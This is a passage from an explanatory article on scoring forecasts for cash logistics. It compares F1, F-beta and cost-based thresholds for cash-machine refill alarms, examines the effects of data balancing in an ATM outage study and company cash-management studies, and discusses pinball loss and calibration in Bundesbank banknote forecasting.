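| False alarms | 10 | 95 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.32 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Cost | 440 | 240 | 1,000 |

Alarm A sends 40 vans and misses 20 cash-outs, so it costs 40 + 20 × 20 = 440. Alarm B sends 140 vans and misses five, so it costs 140 + 5 × 20 = 240. Accuracy ranks B last, below a bank that never sends a van, because such a bank is right on all 950 quiet days out of 1,000. F1 gives no credit for correctly sending no van, so that bank scores zero, but F1 still ranks A well above B.

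B makes 100 more deliveries than A and prevents 15 more cash-outs. The two therefore cost the same when a missed cash-out costs as much as 100/15, or about 6.7, deliveries. B is cheaper when a missed cash-out costs more than that.

A common way to make F1 care more about misses is *F-beta*, which has a parameter $\beta$ for how much more recall matters than precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP+\beta^2\,FN+FP}.$$

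With $\beta=2$, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.66, so the ranking is now right for this bank. The ranking changes at a $\beta$ of about 1.8. The formula weights misses by $\beta^2$, but setting $\beta^2$ to the cost of a miss in deliveries can give the wrong ranking. If a miss costs as much as five deliveries, A costs the equivalent of 140 deliveries and B costs 165, yet F-beta with $\beta^2=5$ ranks B higher. The number of caught cash-outs appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a higher score doesn't always mean a lower cost.

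### When is a van worth sending?

Instead of picking between finished alarms, the bank can ask the forecaster for the probability of a cash-out and decide for itself when to send a van. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule from a *cost matrix*, which lists the cost of each decision under each outcome. In the example, it is:

| | Machine would run out | Machine would not run out |
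|---|---|---|
| Send a van | 1 | 1 |
| Don't send one | 20 | 0 |

If $q$ is the probability that the machine will run out, sending a van costs 1 and not sending one costs $20q$ on average. The van is worth sending when $20q$ is greater than 1, so the threshold is 5%. In general, if a delivery costs $C$ and a missed cash-out costs $L$, the threshold is

$$q^* = \frac{C}{L}.$$

This is the banknote argument from the first section again, with a van in place of the extra note.

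The rule also explains how A and B could both come from the same forecast. Suppose the forecaster sorts the 1,000 machine-days into three groups and gives each group its correct probability.

| Machine-days | Cash-outs | Probability | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 75% | van | van |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | no van | van |
| 860 | 5 | 0.6% | no van | no van |

The alarms differ only in how they treat the middle group. A probability of 15% is well above the 5% threshold, so the bank should send those vans. The break-even cost of 6.7 is 1 divided by 0.15.

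Elkan warns that it is easy to fill in a cost matrix with entries measured from different baselines. The matrix supplied with a well-known data set on German loans gives a cost of 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one. But the bank makes no loan in either case, so its cash flow is the same and the two entries should be equal. The 1 is forgone profit, measured from a different baseline than the 0.

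The equivalent mistake for cash machines is to treat a caught cash-out as free because the alarm was right, even though sending the van costs 1 whether the alarm is right or wrong. If a miss costs 6, the mistaken cost matrix gives totals of 130 for A and 125 for B, so B looks cheaper. Adding the vans sent to caught cash-outs raises the totals to 160 for A and 170 for B, so A is cheaper.

The threshold can also differ from machine to machine. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. For cash, if an empty machine costs as much as 100 deliveries at a railway station and as much as 4 in a quiet suburb, the bank should send a van when the chance of running out reaches 1% at the station and 25% in the suburb, but F1 counts a missed refill at either machine equally.

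A false alarm may also cost less than a full delivery, because an early visit postpones the next one. In the four-day example above, refilling a day early wasted only a quarter of a delivery. The bank would then enter a lower cost for false alarms in the matrix, which lowers the threshold further.

### The threshold that F1 chooses

F1 has its own alarm threshold, which is half the highest F1 that the forecast can reach. In the example with 50 cash-outs, F1 equals twice the number caught, divided by 50 plus the number of alarms. Adding an alarm for a machine with probability $q$ of a cash-out adds $2q$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $2q$ is greater than the current F1, which means $q$ must be more than half of it.

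Alarm A has an F1 of 0.67, so the threshold is 0.33. The middle group, at 15%, falls below it, so the bank would leave those machines alone if it maximized F1. A threshold of 0.33 would suit a bank for which an empty machine costs only as much as three deliveries.

This threshold depends on how predictable cash-outs are, not on $C$ or $L$. If better data raised the highest F1 to 0.9, the threshold would rise to 0.45, and the bank would start ignoring machines with a 40% chance of running out, although its costs had not changed. Because F1 can't exceed 1, its threshold can't exceed one half, so maximising F1 always amounts to assuming that a miss costs at least twice as much as a delivery. That is true for a cash machine, but the minimum is far too low.

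### What balancing the data does to probabilities

Cash-outs and breakdowns are rare, so a model can achieve high accuracy by never predicting one. Many researchers therefore balance the training data so that it has as many cases with the event as without it. Safarzadeh, Jamali and Moshiri (2025) do this in *Enhancing Precision of Automated Teller Machines Network Quality Assessment* for out-of-service machines in a network monitored from Tehran. They count faults in the card reader, keypad or network connection as outages, but they count an empty machine as working because customers can still check their balance.

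Only 0.85% of the records showed an outage. One of the models, a support vector machine, detected none of the outages and still had 99% accuracy. The researchers then used SMOTE, which creates artificial outage records by blending similar real ones, until half the data were outages. Their best model, which combines three others, reached 99.29% accuracy, with 99.5% precision and 99.1% recall for outages.

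These scores seem to come from test data that were also half outages. The accuracy of 99.29% is the plain average of the recall for outages (99.10%) and for working machines (99.49%), as it would be if the two were equally common. In real use, about 85 of every 10,000 records would be outages. The model would detect 84 of them and raise about 51 false alarms among the other 9,915 records, giving a precision of 62%.

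The same correction for two of the simpler models gives a mixed picture.

| | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Precision before balancing | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Recall before balancing | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Precision after balancing, as reported | 0.996 | 0.944 |
| Precision after balancing, at the real outage rate | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Recall after balancing | 0.99 | 0.94 |

LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, shows the usual trade-off. It catches three times as many outages, but most of its alarms are now false. At the real rate, its F1 for outages falls from 0.46 to 0.22, whereas the paper reports a rise in average F1 from 0.73 to 0.94. The random forest, which averages many large trees, appears to double its recall with almost no loss of precision, which looks implausibly good. If the researchers balanced the data before setting aside the test records, many test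 outages would be blends of outages the forest had trained on, and large trees are good at memorising their training data.

The network's existing status reports had a precision of 13% on data with the real outage rate, so the fair comparison is with 62%. A precision of 62% would still be a big improvement if it held up on untouched data.

Balancing also changes what the model's probabilities mean. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one rate of events to another. If a model trained on half-and-half data states a probability $s$, and the real share of events is $b$, the correct probability is

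$$q = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s+(1-b)(1-s)}.$$

For the Tehran outages, a stated probability of 50% means 0.85%, a stated 90% means 7% and a stated 99% means 46%. For the cash-outs in the earlier example, where $b$ is 5%, a stated 50% means 5%.

That last figure is the bank's cost threshold, so balancing the data and sounding the alarm at 50% would be right for that bank, but only by coincidence. In general, this method treats a miss as costing $1/b$ deliveries, where $b$ is the share of machine-days that end in a cash-out, whatever misses and deliveries actually cost the bank. That is 20 deliveries when the share is 5%, but about 118 at the Tehran outage rate. Elkan shows how to choose the proportions to match the bank's costs. To make a 50% alarm correspond to a true threshold of 5%, the bank would keep one quiet day in 19, which reduces 950 quiet days to 50.

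The worse mistake is to balance the data and then apply the cost threshold to the model's probabilities without converting them. A predicted 5% corresponds to a true 0.3%, so the bank would send vans to machines that almost never need a refill. The conversion formula prevents this, but it assumes that resampling leaves the records within each class unchanged. SMOTE adds new records, so the converted probabilities are only approximate.

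Elkan argues that balancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommends training on the data as they are, estimating probabilities, and using those to calculate the lowest-cost decision. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) likewise notes that well-calibrated probabilities with an adjusted threshold can achieve the same outcome as building costs into training.

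### Is there a case for F1?

F1 does have some advantages for a bank that doesn't know its costs. The bank can calculate it without estimating what an empty machine costs, and it isn't inflated by hundreds of days when no refill is needed. It is also low both for a bank that never sends vans and for one that sends them everywhere.

F1 is also a fair measure when the number of vans is fixed. If a bank can make exactly 40 deliveries a day, every alarm it compares will trigger 40 deliveries, so F1 depends only on how many cash-outs each alarm catches. As long as all misses cost the same, the alarm with the highest F1 is also the cheapest, whatever that cost is. Problems arise when the bank uses F1 to decide how many vans to send.

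In that case, not knowing the costs is a weak reason to use F1, because choosing a forecast by F1 still involves an assumption about them. Preferring A to B is right only if a missed cash-out costs less than 6.7 deliveries. A bank manager who can't say whether it costs 15 deliveries or 50 can still be confident that it costs more than 6.7, which is enough to choose B.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object to scoring forecasts at any single fixed threshold. They reviewed work at three research conferences on machine learning, including its fairness and its use in health, and found that most of it evaluated forecasts using a fixed threshold or the top few cases. They recommend scoring the probabilities themselves, with measures such as the Brier score and *log loss*. The Brier score, described in the section on India,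 is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

A and B use the same forecast, so the gap between their F1 scores, 0.67 and 0.47, comes entirely from the threshold. Both have a Brier score of 0.025, compared with 0.048 for a forecaster who predicts a 5% chance of a refill every day.

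The Brier score has a cost interpretation too. Take a threshold $t$ and charge $t$ for each false alarm and $1-t$ for each miss, which are the charges that make $t$ the right threshold. A forecast of $q$ leads to a miss at every threshold above $q$ if the machine runs out, and to a false alarm at every threshold below $q$ if it doesn't. Adding up the charges over all thresholds gives

$$\int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} \quad\text{or}\quad \int_0^q t\,dt = \frac{q^2}{2},$$

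which is half the Brier score in each case. So the Brier score is an average cost for someone who considers every threshold from 0 to 1 equally likely.

If a bank knows that an empty machine costs 10 to 50 times as much as a delivery, its probability threshold for sending a van lies between 2% and 10%, and the other 92% of the range is irrelevant. The ordinary Brier score distinguishes between forecasts of 30% and 60%, although the bank would send a van in both cases. Flores and colleagues derive a clipped version that covers only a chosen range of thresholds. This seems the best fit for a bank with a rough idea of its costs. It evaluates alarms in much the same way that pinball loss near the critical fraction evaluates forecasts of amounts.

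All of this relies on the estimated probabilities being roughly right near the threshold, and for cash-outs those probabilities are small. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that applying a threshold to estimated probabilities is the best approach, given enough data and a model that can represent the true probabilities. If the model can't represent them, the best model depends on the cost ratio, and the paper recommends weighting the training examples by cost instead. A simple model of cash-outs might fit ordinary weekdays well but badly understate the risk before a holiday.

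A more modest remedy is to keep the model and choose its threshold by trial. Elkan suggests this for methods that rank cases correctly but produce probabilities that are too extreme. The software library scikit-learn has a tool that does this using costs the user supplies, and its documentation uses Elkan's loan example. With only a few dozen cash-outs on record, though, the threshold that was cheapest in the past may owe much to luck.

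### Scoring the refill plan itself

Few studies, if any, seem to report F1 for cash-outs. Cash-machine researchers mostly forecast amounts or, as in Greece, levels, and the Tehran classifier deals with broken machines. Some researchers now score the plan that results from a forecast. OVGU's *Contextual Optimization of ATM Inventory*, a university project with Siemens, aims to improve stocking and delivery decisions rather than the accuracy of the demand forecast alone.

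*A QUBO-Based Optimization Framework for ATM Cash Replenishment Scheduling* (2026) shows how such a test can work. It compares an optimised delivery schedule with a simple rule that sends a van when cash falls below a set level. For each, the researchers replay the real daily withdrawals from a past period against the planned deliveries to work out how much cash each machine would have had. They report the total cost of the deliveries and an "average service level", which depends on the size of each shortfall, so it is closer to a fill rate.

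A replay of this kind would answer the question left open by the Greek study's zero. For each machine that ran short under the new schedule, it would give the size of the shortfall, which the bank could multiply by its shortage cost and compare with the savings on vans and interest. The replay would still underestimate shortfalls on days when the real machine had run out, because recorded withdrawals understate demand on those days.

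## A company's cash balance: does a more accurate forecast save money?

A company's shortage cost is easier to establish than a cash machine's, because the company has to pay when it overdraws its bank account. Its records are also more complete, since a payment that the balance couldn't cover shows up as an overdraft. Francisco Salas-Molina and four colleagues used company bank accounts to test whether more accurate forecasts save money in *Empowering cash managers to achieve cost savings by improving predictive accuracy* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2017). They found that savings rose with accuracy, even though they measured accuracy by squared error, which is symmetric.

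### A balance between two limits

The company receives customers' payments into the account and pays suppliers and wages from it, so the balance can rise or fall. The company can transfer money to and from short-term investments, but each transfer has a fixed cost, so correcting every small change would be wasteful. A common policy is to make a transfer only when the balance reaches a lower or upper limit. Salas-Molina, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Guillen (2023), in *A multidimensional review of the cash management problem*, trace such policies back to a 1966 model by Miller and Orr.

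*The utility of cash flow forecasts* (Gormley and Meade, 2007) applied the limits to the balance that the company expects after the day's receipts and payments. If the lower limit is €100,000, the upper limit under the rules in the 2016 study is €150,000. If the forecast balance is €90,000, the company transfers €35,000 in to bring it up to €125,000. If the forecast balance is €160,000, the company transfers €22,500 out to bring it down to €137,500. The lower limit is the safety margin, because the planned balance is never below it and the account goes into overdraft only if the day's net cash flow falls short of the forecast by more than the planned balance.

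Gormley and Meade made forecasts that were barely better than assuming the average cash flow every day. They expected better forecasts to save more money, and the 2016 study was designed to test this.

### Two textile companies

The study used the net daily cash flows of two Spanish textile companies, covering 2,717 working days for one and 1,218 for the other. The standard deviations were about €96,000 and €45,000, and extreme days were more common than in a normal distribution. The researchers capped the most extreme values at five standard deviations, which reduced the flows on some of the days most likely to cause a large overdraft. They also made four altered versions of the data, with milder extremes, more severe extremes or random shocks.

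They compared four types of forecast. An autoregressive model, which uses only past cash flows, did no better than the average. A linear regression, a random forest and a *radial basis function* model, which compares each day with a few typical past cases, did better, mainly by using the day of the week and of the month. The accuracy measure was the squared error divided by that of a forecast that always predicts the past average:

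$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t-y_t)^2}{\sum_t (\bar{y}-y_t)^2}.$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the forecast, $y_t$ the actual cash flow and $\bar y$ the past average. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one only as accurate as the past average scores 1. The researchers averaged this ratio over forecasts from 1 to 100 days ahead.

In the main scenario, a transfer cost €1 to €5, idle money cost 10% to 20% a year and a negative balance cost 30%. The lower limit had three versions, labelled low, medium and high risk, which a single day's cash flow would exhaust on 5%, 10% and 15% of days respectively. The next table shows how much the best forecast for each data set saved compared with always predicting the average.

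| Data | Error ratio | Saving, low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1, milder extremes | 0.67 | 64% | 72% | 54% |
| Company 1 | 0.68 | 64% | 72% | 54% |
| Company 1, wilder extremes | 0.75 | 63% | 73% | 52% |
| Company 1, random shocks | 0.82 | 8% | 45% | 38% |
| Company 2 | 0.93 | 51% | 52% | 44% |
| Company 2, random shocks | 0.95 | 15% | 30% | 28% |

Within each company, forecasts with clearly worse error ratios saved less money. This pattern does not hold across companies. Company 2 cut its costs by about half with a forecast only 7% better than the average by squared error. If errors were normally distributed and the balance stood at the low-risk limit, a 7% improvement would cut overdrafts by only about 17%. Company 2's forecast may have been especially good on days with large payments, which matter most for overdrafts.

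### A penalty of 30% a day

Varying the costs barely changed the percentage savings, but the savings in euros changed almost exactly in proportion to the overdraft penalty. For company 1, the forecast saved €182, €1,398 and €2,034 a day at the three levels of risk. With penalties of 10%, 20% and 40%, the average penalty fell from 30% to 23.3%, and the savings fell to €141, €1,088 and €1,583. Both falls were about 22%, so nearly all the money saved must have been overdraft charges. Adding a transfer charge of 0.1% to 0.4% of the amount moved changed the savings by only €1 a day, presumably because both forecasts led to similar transfers.

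The study gives the interest on idle money per year but no period for the 30% penalty, which must have been daily. At high risk, the account cost about €3,800 a day with the average forecast. At 30% a year, that would require an average overdraft of about €4.6 million, compared with about €12,600 at 30% a day. Salas Molina also calls the 30% a daily penalty in a later example in his thesis, *Data-driven decision-making and its application to the corporate cash management problem* (2017).

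If idle money costs 15% a year, a penalty of 30% a day makes a shortfall about 730 times as expensive as a surplus, and the critical fraction is 0.999. If a bank charged 30% a year instead, the ratio would be 2 and the critical fraction 0.67. The same reduction in overdrafts would then save company 1 between €0.50 and €5.60 a day, which may not pay for building the forecast. The company would also do better with much lower limits.

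Interest on the safety margin also limits what a forecast can save. At low risk, company 1 paid about €100 a day even with its best forecast. I would expect it to hold a balance of around €200,000, which would cost about €80 a day at 15% annual interest and leave little for a better forecast to save. This fits the study's finding that further accuracy saved nothing at that level of risk. It also fits a rerun in the thesis in which idle money cost 3% a year and the low-risk saving was 88%.

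### When accuracy and cost agree

To estimate the savings at other levels of accuracy, the researchers created artificial forecasts by adding random errors to the actual cash flows. The errors were normally distributed with mean zero, and only their spread varied. At high risk, savings rose almost linearly as the error ratio fell, reaching about 100% for a perfect forecast.

With normal errors like these, as the first section showed, a smaller squared error also means a lower cost if the company picks the best safety margin. But the errors needn't be normal, and the margin needn't be the best one. Suppose the company plans for a balance of $m$, and the day turns out better than forecast by $e$, or worse if $e$ is negative. The final balance is $m+e$. With surplus cost $h$ and shortage cost $p$, and errors that average zero, the expected cost is

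$$h\,m + (h+p)\,E\bigl[\max(-m-e,\,0)\bigr].$$

The expectation is the average overdraft. Multiplying every error by 1.5 makes every existing overdraft larger and pushes some days that narrowly avoided an overdraft into one, so the cost cannot fall for any margin $m$ of zero or more. MAE and root mean squared error both rise by half, so they rank the two forecasts in the same order as cost does.

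Symmetric measures are safe when the forecasts' errors average zero and differ only in scale, and the policy supplies the safety margin. They can fail when the errors have different shapes. Suppose that with one forecast, the balance is €10,000 above plan on nine days out of ten and €90,000 below it on the tenth. With another, it is €10,000 below plan on nine days and €90,000 above it on the tenth. Both forecasts have an average error of zero, an MAE of €18,000 and the same mean squared error. With a margin of €20,000, the first leads to a €70,000 overdraft every tenth day and the second never leads to one.

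Better information can also make the measures agree on how to rank two forecasts. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) restates Patton's result that measures consistent for the same quantity, such as the mean, are certain to agree only if both forecasters use their information correctly and one knows everything the other knows. The better-informed forecaster could ignore the extra information, so having it can't make the best forecast worse. Real forecasting models rarely meet these conditions because they contain estimation errors and often use different data.

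In the thesis, which repeated the 2016 study with slightly different models and costs, a more accurate forecast for company 2 saved less money. Regression was the most accurate model for that company, with an error ratio of 0.925, compared with 0.930 for the earlier radial basis function model. But regression saved 27%, 34% and 25% at the three levels of risk, compared with 51%, 52% and 44% in the original study. The change in costs probably doesn't explain this, because company 1's savings at medium and high risk hardly changed.

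### Equal MAE, opposite bias

Suppose a company's net payments are either €90,000 or €110,000 a day, with equal probability. One forecast is always €80,000 and another is always €120,000. Both have an MAE of €20,000, and their mean squared errors are also equal. The company starts each day with the forecast amount plus a margin. Idle money costs 15% a year and an overdraft 30% a day.

| Margin | Daily cost, low forecast | Daily cost, high forecast |
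|---|---|---|
| None | €6,000 | €8 |
| €30,000 for both | €4 | €21 |
| Set from each forecast's past errors | €4 | €4 |

Without a margin, the low forecast leaves the account overdrawn every day. When the company adds €30,000 to both forecasts, the low one covers the larger payment exactly, while the high one leaves an extra €40,000 idle. In the last row, the company adds €30,000 to the low forecast and subtracts €10,000 from the high one, so it holds €110,000 either way. Equal MAE means the forecasts are equally good only in this case, because the adjustments have removed the bias.

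Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, found a similar pattern with real forecasts. They tested 38 forecasting methods on spare parts, most of which had no demand in a typical month, and used the same rule to set the safety margin for each method. More accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders completely, with a rank correlation of −0.56. A weighted moving average was the most accurate but filled only 56% of orders. Croston's method, which estimates the size and frequency of orders separately, ranked 35th in accuracy but filled 86%, because it usually forecast too much. It also required about 50% more stock than the weighted moving average.

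When Chin and colleagues gave each method the margin that minimised its cost, the correlation weakened to −0.28, which could be due to chance. But bigger margins did not fully make up for low forecasts. Even at the largest margin tested, the moving average and TimesFM, a foundation model, filled only 57% to 63% of orders, while methods that forecast too much filled 97% or 98%. For Walmart products, which sell more regularly, more accurate methods tended to provide better service, with a correlation of 0.36.

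Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also used Walmart sales and found that seven models ranked in nearly the same order by MAE and by cost. Two models tied at an MAE of 1.293, but when shortages were five times as expensive as surpluses, one led to costs of 3.85 a day and the other 3.67. These figures imply that the cheaper model overforecast by about 0.10 units on average and the other by only 0.01. The model with the lowest MAE was the cheapest when a shortage cost twice as much as a surplus, but not when it cost five times as much, and the break-even ratio works out at about 3.5. In the simulation, each order equalled the forecast, so a higher forecast was the only protection against shortages.

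In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) note that the link between forecast accuracy and inventory performance is often weak and depends on the products, the ordering policy and the costs. In the spare-parts simulation in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026), the most accurate models did not necessarily have the lowest total cost.

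### Is the forecast worth using at all?

Most of the later evidence on company cash comes from Salas-Molina and co-workers. Salas-Molina's thesis tests a different policy, without fixed limits, on data from 54 small and medium Spanish companies. With forecast errors 40% as large as the usual variation in cash flow, the policy reduced a combined measure of cost and risk by more than 20% compared with making no transfers. But these forecasts were again artificial, with normally distributed errors that averaged zero. Salas-Molina's *Empirical analysis of daily cash flow time-series and its implications for forecasting* reports that real daily cash flows are rarely normally distributed, uncorrelated or stable over time, so the same may well be true of real forecast errors.

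The 2016 study also compared forecasts only with one another and with the average, all within a policy that needs a forecast. In another chapter of the thesis, Salas Molina compares a policy that looks one day ahead with a similar one that uses no forecast. In that example, which had higher transfer costs, looking ahead was worthwhile only if the error ratio was below about 0.2. Company 1's best forecast, with a ratio of 0.68, would have been far too inaccurate.

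## The Bundesbank's branches: how high a quantile to score

With an overdraft penalty of 30% a day, a company should hold enough cash to meet demand on 999 days out of 1,000. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has a stricter target: its branches should never run out of banknotes. Sonnleitner and colleagues tested six ways of forecasting demand at those branches. The method that did best at the 0.9 quantile barely outperformed repeating last week's figures at the 0.99 quantile.

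### Six methods at six branches

The Bundesbank supplies commercial banks and retailers through 31 branches, and its planners forecast each branch's needs by hand once a week. The researchers used daily records from six branches, from 2 January 2017 to 19 May 2022. Orders at each branch for each of the six notes from €5 to €200 give 36 series of withdrawals. Branches can also reissue notes that customers pay in if they are in good condition, so the researchers separately forecast the value of these deposits, the share of each note in them and the share fit for reuse.

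Sonnleitner, Stapf and Wulff (2025), in *Forecasting regional banknote withdrawals and lodgements*, used the seasonal naive forecast as their benchmark and say it mimics the current manual forecast. Exponential smoothing (ETS) and ARIMA, which forecasts from past values and past errors, fit a separate model to each series. ARIMAX adds holidays and other calendar information. The two neural networks, a simple one (MLP) and DeepAR, also use calendar information, but they train on all the series together. For each future day, they output the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, from which any quantile can be calculated.

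Each method forecast the next seven days from 30 dates spread evenly between March 2021 and February 2022. The table shows the errors for withdrawals, divided by those of the naive forecast.

| Method | MAE | Mean squared error | Pinball loss at 0.9 | Pinball loss at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| ETS | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| ARIMA | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
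| MLP | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| ARIMAX | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.15 |

DeepAR roughly halves the naive forecast's pinball loss at the 0.9 quantile but cuts it by only 1% at 0.99, where ETS cuts it by a third. On the three deposit data sets, DeepAR also does better than ETS at 0.9 and worse at 0.99. For a bank using these forecasts without adjustment, DeepAR is the better choice if a shortfall costs nine times as much as a surplus, but ETS or the MLP is better if it costs 99 times as much.

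### Small errors, smaller margins

A forecast of a high quantile is a central estimate plus a margin, and the margin depends on how large the forecaster expects the errors to be. A forecaster who makes small errors can still underestimate them and set the margin too low.

Suppose demand averages 100,000 and two forecasters, A and B, make normally distributed errors that average zero. A's errors have a standard deviation of 14,000, but A believes it is 9,000. B's have a standard deviation of 20,000, and B knows this.

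| | A | A with the right spread | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss at 0.9 | 2,767 | 2,457 | 3,510 |
| Days with demand above the 0.9 quantile | 20.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Pinball loss at 0.99 | 624 | 373 | 533 |
| Days with demand above the 0.99 quantile | 6.7% | 1% | 1% |

At the 0.9 quantile, A's smaller errors more than make up for its thin margin. At 0.99, each unit of shortfall counts 99 times as much as a unit of surplus, and A scores worse than B. Underestimating the spread raises A's pinball loss by 13% at 0.9 and by 67% at 0.99.

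B's forecast is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. If $q_t$ is the forecast of the $\alpha$-quantile for day $t$, calibration over $n$ days means that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{D_t\le q_t\}\approx\alpha,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when demand is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise.

If two forecasts are calibrated and have normal errors with a constant spread, the ratio of their pinball losses equals the ratio of their standard deviations at every quantile level. For ETS and the naive forecast, the standard deviation ratio is about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55), and the pinball ratios are close to it, at 0.70 for the 0.9 quantile and 0.67 for the 0.99 quantile. For DeepAR and the naive forecast, the standard deviation ratio is 0.64, but the pinball ratio rises from 0.48 for the 0.9 quantile to 0.99 for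 the 0.99 quantile. This suggests that DeepAR's margins are too small, although the check is rough because the scores average over 36 series and demand varies more on some weekdays than on others.

Sonnleitner and colleagues suspect overfitting. A network that fits its training days closely makes small errors on them, so it learns a small spread, but its errors on new days are larger. The normal distribution is probably not the only cause, since the MLP uses it too. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?*, found the opposite problem when they attached normal distributions to pretrained forecasting models, whose margins became too wide.

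### Calibrated but useless

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast good. A forecaster who gives the 0.9 quantile of all past demand every day is calibrated if demand is stable, but the branch holds as much cash for a quiet Tuesday as for the Friday before Christmas. Pinball loss penalises the extra surplus on the Tuesday and the shortfall on the Friday.

Because pinball loss combines calibration with the size of the margins, a forecast can score well without being well calibrated. Adler and colleagues found that, on a set of blood-glucose readings, ARIMA had a slightly lower pinball loss than the pretrained model TiRex, 56.3 against 56.6. But ARIMA's stated probabilities were off by 14 percentage points on average and TiRex's by 3. A bank should still choose between finished forecasts by pinball loss, because it measures cost, but a calibration check can reveal that a simple correction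 would make one of them much cheaper.

An average over all days can also hide errors that cancel. If a branch stocks cash up to the forecast 0.9 quantile and runs out on half of all Fridays but never from Monday to Thursday, it runs out on 10% of working days, as intended, even though the forecast is too low for Fridays. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports an example from hourly traffic speeds. One model's stated probabilities were off by less than one percentage point over all hours combined, but by up to 38 points at particular hours of the day.

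### Service level plotted against stock

Sonnleitner and colleagues also simulated the branches ordering notes according to each forecast. Every day from 30 July 2021 to 30 April 2022, the simulated branch ordered enough to return to its order-up-to level, a quantile of total demand over a lead time of 7, 14 or 21 days. They repeated this for six target service levels between 0.5 and 0.99.

They plotted the results with average stock on the horizontal axis and the achieved service level on the vertical axis. Each method has a curve with one point per target, and a dotted line shows how far each point is from its target. The best curves are closest to the top left, where a branch gets a high service level from little stock.

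DeepAR had the best curve but fell short of its targets, while the other methods almost always exceeded theirs. Forecasters A and B show how a method can have the best curve and still fall short of its targets.

| Target | A's load | A's service level | B's load | B's service level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 111,500 | 79.5% | 125,600 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 120,900 | 93.3% | 146,500 | 99% |

With A's forecasts, a load of 132,600 would be enough for a 99% service level, so A's curve lies to the left of B's. But A's 0.99 quantile is 120,900. To get 132,600, a manager would have to use A's 0.99985 quantile.

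The curve shows how good a forecast could be if the bank chose the right target for it, while pinball loss at 0.99 measures the penalty for using the stated quantile without correcting it. DeepAR is therefore the better choice for a bank that can correct its margins, at least at moderate service levels. DeepAR fell short of the highest target, 0.99, so its curve ends below 99% and doesn't show how much stock it would require at the service levels a central bank cares about.

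ARIMAX came second in the simulation, although its MAE was worse than the naive forecast's. The study doesn't explain why, but the simulation differs from the accuracy test in ways that could help ARIMAX. Daily errors can cancel over the lead time. If demand is 100 on Monday and 200 on Tuesday, forecasts of 200 and 100 have an MAE of 100 but get the total right. A constant bias also does little harm to a curve of stock against service level, because it raises or lowers both together. ARIMAX exceeded its targets, so its poor score at 0.99 may come from holding too much stock rather than too little.

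### What does a service level of 100% mean?

According to Sonnleitner and colleagues, a central bank's branches require a service level of 100%. The critical fraction reaches 1 only if a shortfall is infinitely expensive or a surplus costs nothing. If demand is normally distributed, no finite stock can achieve a 100% service level.

The next table shows the effects of slightly lower levels. The loads are for the example machine, whose demand has a mean of 100,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. The last column is based on 186 separate stocks, one for each of six denominations at each of 31 branches, over 250 working days.

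| Service level | Shortage cost ÷ surplus cost | Load | Shortages a year across 186 stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 146,500 | 465 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 161,800 | 47 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 174,400 | 5 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 185,300 | 0.5 |

Raising the load by 26% reduces shortages from 465 a year to one every two years. This looks cheap, particularly for a central bank, which loses no interest on notes in its own vaults and pays mainly for storage and transport. But the last two rows assume that demand follows a normal distribution far beyond anything in the records.

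In their 2025 policy brief, Sonnleitner and colleagues add that central banks meet the 100% target with large central reserves and strategic stocks, not just regional transport. A shortage at the branch can then have a finite cost, because an emergency delivery can cover it. If delivering a note at short notice costs 200 times as much as storing it for the period, the critical fraction is 200/201, or about 0.995. The 100% target in this case applies to the branch and the reserve together.

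A shared reserve saves less if all branches run short on the same day. Correlations in demand for €5 notes between pairs of the six branches range from 0.73 to 0.93, with an average of 0.84. If forecast errors were equally correlated, a joint reserve for six similar branches would have to be 93% as large as six separate reserves combined, compared with 41% if the errors were independent. The true figure is probably in between, because some of the correlation comes from the weekly pattern, which the forecasts already include.

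### Two bad days could decide the score

The study has 36 × 30 × 7 = 7,560 errors for withdrawals, and demand should exceed a calibrated 0.99 quantile in about 76 of them. If the errors were independent, the count would normally fall between 59 and 93.

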